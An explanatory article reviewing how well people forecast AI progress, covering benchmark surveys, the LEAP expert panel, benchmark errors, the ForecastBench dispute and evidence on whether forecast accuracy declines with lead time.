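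Three AI Futures Project staff members did well, placing 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, though staff could choose whether to show their names. Lifland kept his rank private because he was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and progress becomes extremely fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The group's staff ranked well against other forecasters even though its scenario overestimated the pace of progress in 2025.

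### Two exercises in self-correction

Ajeya Cotra, who had written about the surprise on MATH in 2022, answered the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024 and came third, though some of her errors were large. She reviewed her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, because OpenAI announced o3 about a week after she answered. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion and wrote that she had "completely bombed" that question.

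Cotra noticed that she had misread the revenue question as asking for the total over 2025, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. She still thought the fair comparison was with $30 billion, because she had made her forecast by multiplying the survey's starting value, which was annualised. A friend who looked into the starting value thought it was too low. If so, Cotra considered her forecast only "somewhat" too pessimistic.

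Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning security researcher, argued in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) that many people with very confident opinions about AI would have been equally confident five years earlier. He asked readers to answer 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, on subjects from laundry robots to the value of the leading AI companies, and to give a 90% interval for each quantity.

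Before any of the questions had resolved, *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) showed that the readers who answered them were overconfident. One question asked what share of the entrants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. Each reader's interval should have had a 90% chance of containing the result, but the intervals were so narrow and scattered that at least half will miss it, whatever it is. Readers who were unsure could have answered 0 to 100%. Carlini found the same pattern on every question, and he worries that it affects both people who think AGI is about to arrive and people who think language models are a fad.

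His argument doesn't require knowing any outcomes. Let c(x) be the share of readers whose interval contains the value x. If c(x) is at most 0.5 for every x, then its average is also at most 0.5, whatever probabilities are assigned to the values of x. Calibration requires an average of 0.9, so the group is overconfident, though we can't tell from this which members are.

AI Digest's respondents seem to have done much better than Carlini's readers, with 77% of their 80% intervals containing the result. They forecast one year ahead instead of two to five, and they could see the current values. Only a little over a third of those who answered a question gave a valid interval, and these may have been the more careful forecasters. Carlini's readers also had a harder target, since a 90% interval needs to include unlikely outcomes that an 80% interval can leave out.

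### When the benchmark is faulty

Benchmark forecasts predict a published number, so it's fair to score them against that number. But their accuracy is imperfect evidence of how well people foresaw AI progress, because the number also depends on mistakes in the benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of respondents expecting too much progress. The median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. The benchmark has 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves one if its code passes a set of automatic tests. Respondents had sensible reasons for their forecasts, since AI companies work hard on this benchmark in particular and scores often climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch was puzzled that the result wasn't closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty problems had capped scores near 80%, because the share of faulty problems was 5–10% in other analyses and the models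 Epoch had run had together solved 87% of the problems.

OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026. It covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly but got no credit for those 82 would score 83.6%, so it would need to pass at least 22 of them to reach the forecast of 88%.

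The audit seems to weaken Epoch's doubt but doesn't settle the matter. Models have solved 87% of the set, so they can evidently pass some of the faulty problems. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores up. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect of the two defects, so the seven-point miss doesn't show that the respondents were too optimistic about AI coding. Professional developers had checked all 500 problems for OpenAI before the survey, so the organisers had good reason to trust the set.

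FrontierMath also had faults. In June 2026 its developer, Epoch, released a corrected version, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The survey's result of 40.7% came from the old version. If wrong answer keys lowered that score, the models were better at the mathematics than it suggests, and the respondents' forecast of 40% underestimated the models' ability. Scores could also be too high, because models could sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without solving the problem properly. The 24% that respondents saw for o3 came from OpenAI's own test, while the final result came from Epoch's evaluations, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

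Some of the other results depended on choices that have nothing to do with errors in the problems:

- The RE-Bench question was about seven tasks, but the score of 1.13 covers only five. It belongs to Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them.
- OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of tasks rely on live data from the web. Epoch first gave the result as 66.3% and later as 72.6%, which doubled the error in the median forecast from about 6 points to 13.
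- On Cybench, Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks. This hardly matters, since 32 correct answers come to 82% of 39 and 80% of 40.

No plausible correction for these problems would turn the benchmark forecasts into misses as large as those in the 2021 contest. But the problems do make it unwise to rank groups of forecasters by small differences in accuracy, such as the one between people who expected HLMI early and people who expected it late.

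### Forecasts for 2026

The organisers ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (how much AI helps the people who use it). It closed on 25 January 2026. The organisers don't appear to have published the median forecasts yet, but there are markets on some of the same questions, and Cotra has published forecasts on similar ones.

Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* uses the survey's question about the hardest section of FrontierMath. In February, traders thought a score of 60–70% most likely and gave only a 4% chance to 90% or more. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the corrected problems, according to QbitAI's September report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Under its rules, the market will resolve on an updated version if the difficulty is comparable. The original section had 50 problems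 and the corrected one has 43. If the other seven had no valid answer, the highest possible score on the original was 86%, so bets on 90% or more could win only if the market resolves on the corrected version.

Another market, Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, is based on the survey's question about a YouGov poll of Americans. In April, traders gave about an 85% chance that more people would see drawbacks than benefits in the year's last poll.

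Cotra published her medians in mid-January. One of the measures, the task horizon, comes from the testing organisation METR. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Another, Epoch's Capabilities Index, combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score.

| Measure | Value in January 2026 | Cotra's median for December 2026 | Latest figure |
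|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | At least 16 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 167 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | About $135 billion without xAI |

Cotra's index forecast almost exactly matched the existing trend of 15.5 points a year. Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* put the index at 167 in September, so progress is slightly ahead of her forecast. The revenue figure is less certain because it combines Reuters' report of more than $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July with Axios's report of nearly $70 billion for OpenAI in late September, both based on unnamed sources. If these amounts are roughly right, Cotra has underestimated revenue for the second year running, although the total is well below her 80th percentile of $300 billion.

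It may never be clear how accurate the task-horizon forecast was. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra had said that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours. By early March, she considered her forecast clearly too conservative.

She also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, giving about 80% to each of five easier ones and 20% to each of five harder ones. When she checked them in August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, as it had finished a Pokémon game and several systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also produce a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and she thought it would likely make a coherent four-minute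 video by the end of the year. Among the harder tasks, only writing a publishable mathematics paper was in doubt. AI had solved more than a dozen open problems, but several people told her that it couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities still look reasonable, because she expected about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and that remains a likely result. But the scoring is loose, because she relied heavily on two AI models to look for evidence, and they disagreed about the birthday party. She also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Partly for that reason, she saw no need to automatically raise her January estimates for more extreme events, such as the 10% chance she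 had given to near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year.

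## Repeated expert panels since 2025

Cotra could see how her expectations had changed because she answered similar questions two years in a row. The Forecasting Research Institute now tracks the expectations of hundreds of people this way through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to run for about three years. Roughly once a month, members get five or six questions about AI, some of which resolve within months and others in 2040 or later.

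### Who answers

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 339 experts had completed at least one survey by the panel's public launch in November 2025: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also take part. The institute wanted experts policymakers would be likely to consult, and ten of the computer scientists are among the 200 most cited authors in AI.

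Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for answering every survey, and superforecasters earn up to $1,000. The institute also gives prizes for accuracy, measured with proper scoring rules, and for the best written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes, so most of them don't seem to be guessing.

Only 280 of the about 4,000 people on the institute's candidate lists, or 7%, had completed a survey. The other experts came mainly through recommendations. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited, while employees of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. When the institute weighted the answers to correct for these differences, the results barely changed. But weighting can only correct for recorded traits, and computer scientists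 who don't take AI forecasts seriously are unlikely to spend 44 minutes a month making them.

Experts' professions explain little of their disagreement. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

A group's forecasts can cover a wide range because each person is unsure or because people disagree with one another. LEAP can separate these causes, since on many numerical questions it asks each person for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. For an outcome X and a randomly chosen expert i,

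Var(X) = average of Var(X | i) + variance of E(X | i)

where Var(X | i) measures how unsure expert i is, and E(X | i) is that expert's mean forecast. Across all such questions, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total and disagreement for 51%.

Disagreement among experts makes up a larger share of the uncertainty as lead time grows. On one question, about the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast was 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 for 2030. Disagreement made up 35% of the variance for 2025 and 47% for 2030. In standard deviations, disagreement grew from about 3 points to 15, while individual uncertainty grew from about 5 to 16. So on this question, the choice of expert affects a forecast for 2030 much more than one for 2025.

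### What repetition adds

If two separate surveys give different averages, opinion may have changed, or different people may have answered. Asking the same people twice removes that ambiguity and also gives a more precise estimate of the change. Suppose n people answer in each survey, their answers have variance σ², and a person's two answers have correlation ρ. The variance of the estimated change is

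2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

with the same people, and 2σ²/n with two separate groups. If ρ were 0.7, 264 repeat respondents would measure the change as precisely as 880 new people in each survey. The benefit shrinks if people drop out for reasons connected with their views. LEAP lost 23% of its experts between the first and second waves, but only 4% between the second and third.

Repeated forecasts can also reveal that a panel is reacting too slowly to evidence, which a single forecast can't. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now. For someone who uses the evidence well, the expected revision is therefore zero, although many small falls may balance a few large rises. If the panel kept raising its forecasts of AI progress, with no large cuts to balance the increases, that would suggest it was reacting too slowly, even on questions about 2040 that nobody can score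 yet. One upward revision wouldn't show this, because the news may have been surprising.

A running panel can also replace questions that have become too easy. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had to keep the benchmarks it started with, while LEAP can add new ones every month. LEAP's forecasts still depend on the quality of the background information respondents receive. For the question about work hours, the institute told respondents that the current share was 2%, based on an early version of a research paper. A later version put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% for 2030 was nine times the figure respondents saw, and the same growth from 4.1% would have given 37%. AI Digest's revenue question also used an outdated starting value.

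### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The clearest early miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In the fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute wrote up the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report, concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

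A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the survey opened, the four best models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. In the commenter's view, AI as a whole had therefore advanced from three problems to five, which is less dramatic than a rise from 7% to 33%. But the question was about the best single model, so the forecast of 14%, or about two problems, was still wrong.

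The small set creates another difficulty because the best result on any set counts. The platform keeps changing its problems, and the institute says the question will now resolve at 33% or higher, whatever happens on later sets. Suppose a model could solve 20% of such problems on average, and its results on different problems were independent. It would solve five or more of 15 about 16% of the time, and would do so at least once in four sets about 51% of the time. A model can therefore score 33% even if its true success rate is well below that, and forecasters who considered only the models' average ability would have forecast too low a score.

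The eighth wave asked about METR's task horizon at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' median would be right only if the record rose by about another 18 minutes in almost eight months, which is possible but would be an abrupt slowdown.

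The experts' answers already implied a slowdown, but a later one. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December, doubling about every seven months. But their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take roughly two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' date was 2028, or about 10 to 20 months per doubling, and the public's was 2037. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no one person held both views. Some respondents may also have doubted that METR would keep measuring. Even so, it's hard to see why doublings would start taking at least four times as long just after the year they were asked about.

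In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath to rise from 19% to 75% by 2030. The public's median was 50%. The record reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, so about two-fifths of the rise experts expected over five years happened in roughly half a year. The question covers Tiers 1–3, which are easier than the Tier 4 problems on which GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. A model that good at the hardest problems would probably exceed 75% on the rest, which would mean the experts' median forecast was about four years too late. The result could still depend on whether the question resolves on the old version of the benchmark or on Epoch's corrected one.

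The panel's boldest mathematical forecast is harder to check. It concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, of which mathematicians have solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve or "substantially assist" in solving one. Their median forecast was 60% by 2040, but a quarter gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%.

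In September 2026, OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of one of the unsolved problems. The Next Web's October article *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* covers a larger set of results from the same model. OpenAI warned that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. It is unclear whether independent mathematicians have verified the Navier–Stokes claim. If it holds up, the experts' 60% forecast would have a fairly good Brier score of 0.16, although most of them presumably expected it to take much longer.

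The Forecasting Research Institute also studied forecasts about biological weapons, publishing *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* on 1 July 2025, shortly after LEAP began. Epoch was probably referring to this study when it noted that superforecasters and biologists, like AI Digest's respondents, hadn't expected models to give people with only basic training so much help so soon.

All these missed forecasts were too low, as they were bound to be, because a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until its date arrives. Some of the panel's forecasts for 2030, such as 7% of US electricity going to AI or 20% of ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, may turn out to be too high, but nobody will know for several years. LEAP's first questions came due at the end of 2025, but the institute doesn't appear to have published any accuracy scores yet.

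The institute has published one related comparison, between members of LEAP's public sample who had been accurate in earlier forecasting studies and members who had not. Neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other. The persuasion tournament also found no link between accuracy and long-range views, but its participants were almost all experts or proven forecasters, so their skill may have varied too little to reveal one. Skill should vary more in a sample of the public. The LEAP result makes it a little less likely that good near-term forecasters in general share a distinctive view of AI's future, although the institute recruited many of the people compared because they had worked hard in its previous projects.

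### How repeat respondents changed their minds

In the first and eighth waves, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is for the century (electricity), level 9 for the millennium (agriculture) and level 10 for the epoch (the rise of humans). Respondents split their probability across the levels, and the institute used those probabilities to calculate a weighted average level.

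A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, about nine months apart. The table gives the average level they expected, and the average for members of the public who also answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Individual forecasts moved more than the averages show. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most popular choice had changed by 2026 from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", with 43%.

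Superforecasters moved towards the experts, and the gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. In the 2022 tournament, months of argument had hardly changed the gap on extinction. News about AI may persuade superforecasters more than experts' arguments do, or they may find it easier to revise a view about importance than one about human extinction. The convergence doesn't show that either group is right. It also provides little information about timing. In the same wave, the median superforecaster put AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, both assuming it arrives this century.

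### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first wave described three futures for 2030. In the "slow" one, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the "rapid" one, it outperforms any human programmer, writes prize-worthy novels and develops cures for cancer. The "moderate" future falls between these two. Experts forecast what percentage of LEAP's panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each future best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

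The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* presented these numbers as the chance of each future. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is a different thing from a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks that 80% of the panel would recognise it if it happened and 10% would choose it even if it didn't. The expected vote share is

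0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

so the right answer to the question is 17%, although the expert's probability is 10%. The two numbers are equal only in special cases, for instance if the whole panel would agree whatever happened.

One of the paper's authors at first defended the original wording. The question took its unusual form so that a later vote by the panel would give the institute a definite result to score and pay prizes on, even for a subject as vague as the general level of AI progress. But within a month of publication, the institute had changed the paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid future. The correction matters because the number had been the main evidence for comparing experts with the heads of AI companies, several of whom predict something like the rapid future before 2030.

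Readers also complained that there was no option below "slow", which includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. The author who had defended the wording replied, in a personal capacity, that respondents only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered any slower progress. That gave respondents who expected less progress an option to choose, but calling this much progress "slow" may have encouraged people to see it as the minimum.

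The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked experts for forecasts conditional on these futures. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

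The tenth wave, which closed on 7 July 2026 and appears to be the latest with published results, covered the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid, and expects average life satisfaction to stay about the same either way.

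A forecast that assumes a particular rate of AI progress can be scored only if that progress occurs, which delays scoring even on near-term questions. Experts forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 would be $25 billion if AI progress by 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's figure should be available long before anyone can tell which forecast to compare it with. The difference between two such forecasts also isn't necessarily the effect of AI, since a world with rapid progress might differ in other ways, such as having more investment or fewer wars.

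The ninth wave also shows how much one word in a question can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first limit a new AI system's release to the public for safety reasons. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030, and the experts' median for 2028 was 25%. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, so forecasters who correctly expected governments to start intervening soon have so far received no credit.

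### The dispute over ForecastBench

In LEAP's fifth wave, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own benchmark of forecasting accuracy. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In its short summary, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to that description. Many superforecasters who gave early dates had also explained why an AI victory would mean little. The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from a single exercise in 2024. Many of its questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where AI benefits from being able to process a lot of numbers. The institute also tests many systems every two weeks, so one may eventually come out ahead by luck. The summary mentioned that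 people disagreed about the milestone's significance but left out these reasons.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies. LEAP also recruited its superforecasters through the company. Still, its central point is sound. Someone can predict an early date for a benchmark score without predicting that AI will soon forecast better than people.

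The date may have been too late. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish several AI systems' accuracy from that of superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI. A p-value that high means only that the data don't show a difference. The institute said the results fit parity better than a clear AI lead.

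Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) replied that the 2024 forecasts came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. It also noted that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. A system that copies the market could score well without forecasting independently.

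Later evidence from Metaculus partly addresses the complaint about old human forecasts, because people and AI systems forecast at the same time in its contests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the summer 2026 contest, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. ForecastBench should soon have a more recent human comparison, since the institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the autumn of 2026.

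## Whether accuracy falls as lead time grows

Nobody can score LEAP's forecasts for 2030 or 2040 yet, and the AI questions that Prieto scored all resolved within about two years. Forecasts on other subjects have a longer record. In the largest public collections of scored forecasts, it is hard to find a decline in accuracy as lead time grows, even though accuracy should fall because more can happen in five years than in five weeks.

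### The tournaments that produced superforecasters

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on world affairs from 2011 to 2015, and Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won it. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers the tournament's first two years, in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events.

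Each year of the tournament lasted about nine months, so lead times were short. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, says the questions were generally about events more than a month but less than a year away. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* also says the events typically resolved within 12 months.

Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, according to a passage Kokotajlo quotes from Tetlock's book on the project. In a seminar, Tetlock said that superforecasters looking 400 days ahead did about as well as regular people looking about 80 days ahead, though Kokotajlo found the accompanying graph hard to interpret.

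It's tempting to assume that this advantage lasts for decades, but it could disappear. Suppose the expected Brier score rises with lead time from 0 towards 0.25, the score for always answering 50%:

S(t) = 0.25 × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where t is the lead time in years and τ sets how slowly accuracy fades. Let τ be one year for regular forecasters and three years for superforecasters, who can then always look three times as far ahead with the same accuracy. One year ahead, superforecasters score 0.07 and regular forecasters 0.16. Ten years ahead, the scores are 0.24 and 0.25, so the advantage is worth almost nothing. These numbers are only an illustration, but results at 300 or 400 days can't rule out a curve like this one.

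The project's researchers also grouped questions as short, medium or long term. According to Kokotajlo, forecasters who were accurate on one group tended to be accurate on the others. This is some reason to choose forecasters for longer-term questions by their record on shorter-term ones, although even the long-term questions in this project mostly resolved within a year.

Tetlock's earlier project on expert political judgment had longer lead times, of one, three and five years. In his later book, he wrote that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by five years. He also saw no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond "the excruciatingly obvious". *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) is more cautious. It reports that accuracy fell with distance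 for specialists and generalists alike, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. But the main project had no data to show whether forecasting is futile beyond three to five years, and the researchers have since scored only a small extra set of forecasts at 10 and 25 years.

### Two websites where distant forecasts did no worse

niplav looked for a decline in two public datasets. One had about 44,000 forecasts on 13,356 yes/no questions from PredictionBook, a hobbyists' site where anyone can write a question and decide its answer. The other had about 48,000 data points on 557 Metaculus questions. The correlation between lead time and Brier score was −0.02 on PredictionBook and +0.02 on Metaculus. The negative sign means that PredictionBook's users were very slightly more accurate on distant events than on near ones.

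The Metaculus sample was smaller than it looked because the site's public data gave only the crowd's median, at up to 101 moments per question, and the median usually changes little from one moment to the next. niplav later obtained 228,872 individual forecasts on 916 questions, and the correlation rose to 0.08. On average, the Brier score got worse by about 0.025 for each extra year of lead time, a noticeable decline that is four to five times as steep as the first estimate.

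niplav rewrote the analysis almost completely after a reader found a fatal flaw in an earlier version. In a later comment, niplav warned that it might still contain mistakes.

Charles Dillon, who had studied Metaculus' AI questions, separately analyzed 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts by 1,846 people and found that distant forecasts scored better than nearer ones. The "expected" column shows the score the forecasters would have earned if events had happened exactly as often as they predicted.

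| Lead time | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected Brier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

Expected scores are lower for probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. The expected score fell by 0.020 between the first row and the last, and the actual score fell by 0.022. Nearly all of the apparent improvement therefore comes from forecasters giving more extreme probabilities to distant events. In the data behind Dillon's calibration charts, 44% of forecasts more than five years ahead were below 10%, compared with 27% of those less than a year ahead. The distant questions were probably easier because more of them were about events that almost everyone could see were unlikely.

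Dillon found that accuracy on Metaculus was slightly lower at longer lead times. Across 798 questions, the crowd's Brier score was 0.151 for lead times under a year and just under 0.17 for longer ones.

Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023) found no relationship between how long a question ran and how accurate the crowd was. The correlation was 0.01 across 1,374 resolved questions and 0.03 across the 33 about AI. With so few AI questions, the true correlation for them could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. Grilo also averaged the crowd's score over each question's whole life, so accurate late forecasts could hide inaccurate early ones. GJ Open's published scores have the same problem because they average a forecaster's daily Brier scores.

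### Comparing questions and following one question

Easy questions can hide a decline in accuracy as lead time grows. For example, suppose forecasters answer one question about a close election and another about whether a stable border will move. The table gives the probability they assign to the correct answer, with the Brier score in brackets.

| Lead time | Close election | Stable border | Average Brier score |
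|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% (0.16) | No forecast | 0.16 |
| 1 year | 50% (0.25) | 90% (0.01) | 0.13 |
| 5 years | No forecast | 80% (0.04) | 0.04 |

The earlier forecast is worse on each question. But in an example of Simpson's paradox, the average score improves from 0.16 at a lead time of one month to 0.04 at five years, because only the border question has a five-year forecast.

The two effects can be separated exactly. For a score S and lead time t,

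Cov(S, t) = average covariance within questions + covariance between question averages

where a positive covariance means that scores get worse as lead time grows. In the example, with time in years, this is 0.0253 − 0.1106 = −0.0853. The first term reflects the loss of accuracy on each question, and the second reflects the difference in difficulty between them.

niplav's data show the same pattern. On PredictionBook, questions that took longer to resolve received slightly better scores, with a correlation of −0.05. When niplav followed individual questions instead, forecasts tended to improve as the resolution date approached, on both sites. niplav concluded that easier long questions explain at least part of PredictionBook's odd result, but suspected that they couldn't explain all of it.

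People understandably ask easier questions about the distant future. Nobody could expect to name the US president 25 years ahead, so Tetlock and colleagues scored long-range forecasts about borders and nuclear weapons, which change slowly. niplav notes that population and climate are easier to model than elections and markets. The arrival of AGI isn't a slow-moving quantity with a long record, so PredictionBook's good scores at long lead times give little reason to trust AGI forecasts.

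Following one question over time removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show how accurate a ten-year forecast would be. niplav fitted a straight line to the scores on each question and averaged the slopes. On Metaculus, the Brier score got worse by about 0.003 for each extra day of lead time. At that rate, it would exceed 1, the worst possible Brier score, within a year. The slope is probably this steep largely because some questions last only a few weeks, and their scores can improve sharply in days as the answer becomes obvious.

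### When a forecast becomes a guess

niplav also tried to estimate the lead time at which forecasts become no better than guessing, taking a Brier score of 0.24 as the cut-off. A forecaster who always gave 51% to the correct answer would score about that. Two different curves fitted to the same data gave very different answers.

| Data | Curve starting at 0.125 | Curve starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|
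| Metaculus, public data | 3.6 years | 75 days |
| Metaculus, individual forecasts | 638 days | 111 days |
| PredictionBook | 18 years | Under a day |

The second curve assumes perfect accuracy at resolution. Forecasts made just before resolution had an average score of about 0.16, so the curve had to rise almost immediately to fit them. niplav preferred the first curve because people can clearly predict some things more than 100 days ahead. But the 18-year figure for PredictionBook goes well beyond the longest lead time in the data, so it depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

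Both curves also level off at 0.25, but forecasters' actual scores don't have to. Someone who knows only that 10% of events of a certain kind happen can say 10% every time and expect a score of 0.09 at any lead time. An overconfident forecaster can score worse than 0.25. Forecasting is therefore unlikely to fail beyond the same number of years for every subject.

### Too many expected events

Distant forecasts were worse in one respect, because the further ahead people looked, the more they overestimated the chance that something would happen. For PredictionBook users with at least 25 forecasts, Dillon fitted lines relating stated probabilities to how often the events happened. The table shows what those lines imply for a forecast of 70%.

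| Lead time | How often events given 70% happened |
|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 64% |
| 1–3 years | 53% |
| 3–5 years | 54% |
| Over 5 years | 49% |

These figures are rough. The same method gives a negative probability for a 10% forecast made more than five years ahead, and the calibration chart for that group had only 166 forecasts above 60%. But the Metaculus crowd erred in the same direction. Its forecasts were well calibrated when made less than a year ahead, but when it forecast further ahead, events happened less often than it predicted.

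This is compatible with PredictionBook's better Brier scores at long lead times because most of the distant forecasts were low. If 44% of forecasts are below 10%, and most of those events don't happen, the average score can be good even when the forecasts of 70% are badly wrong.

Dillon's main explanation is that people neglect how rarely such events happen. PredictionBook questions usually ask whether a particular event will occur, and forecasters may be reluctant to give a plausible story a very low probability. He also considered whether people default to 50% when they know little about a distant event, but found a smaller share of forecasts at 50% when lead times were long.

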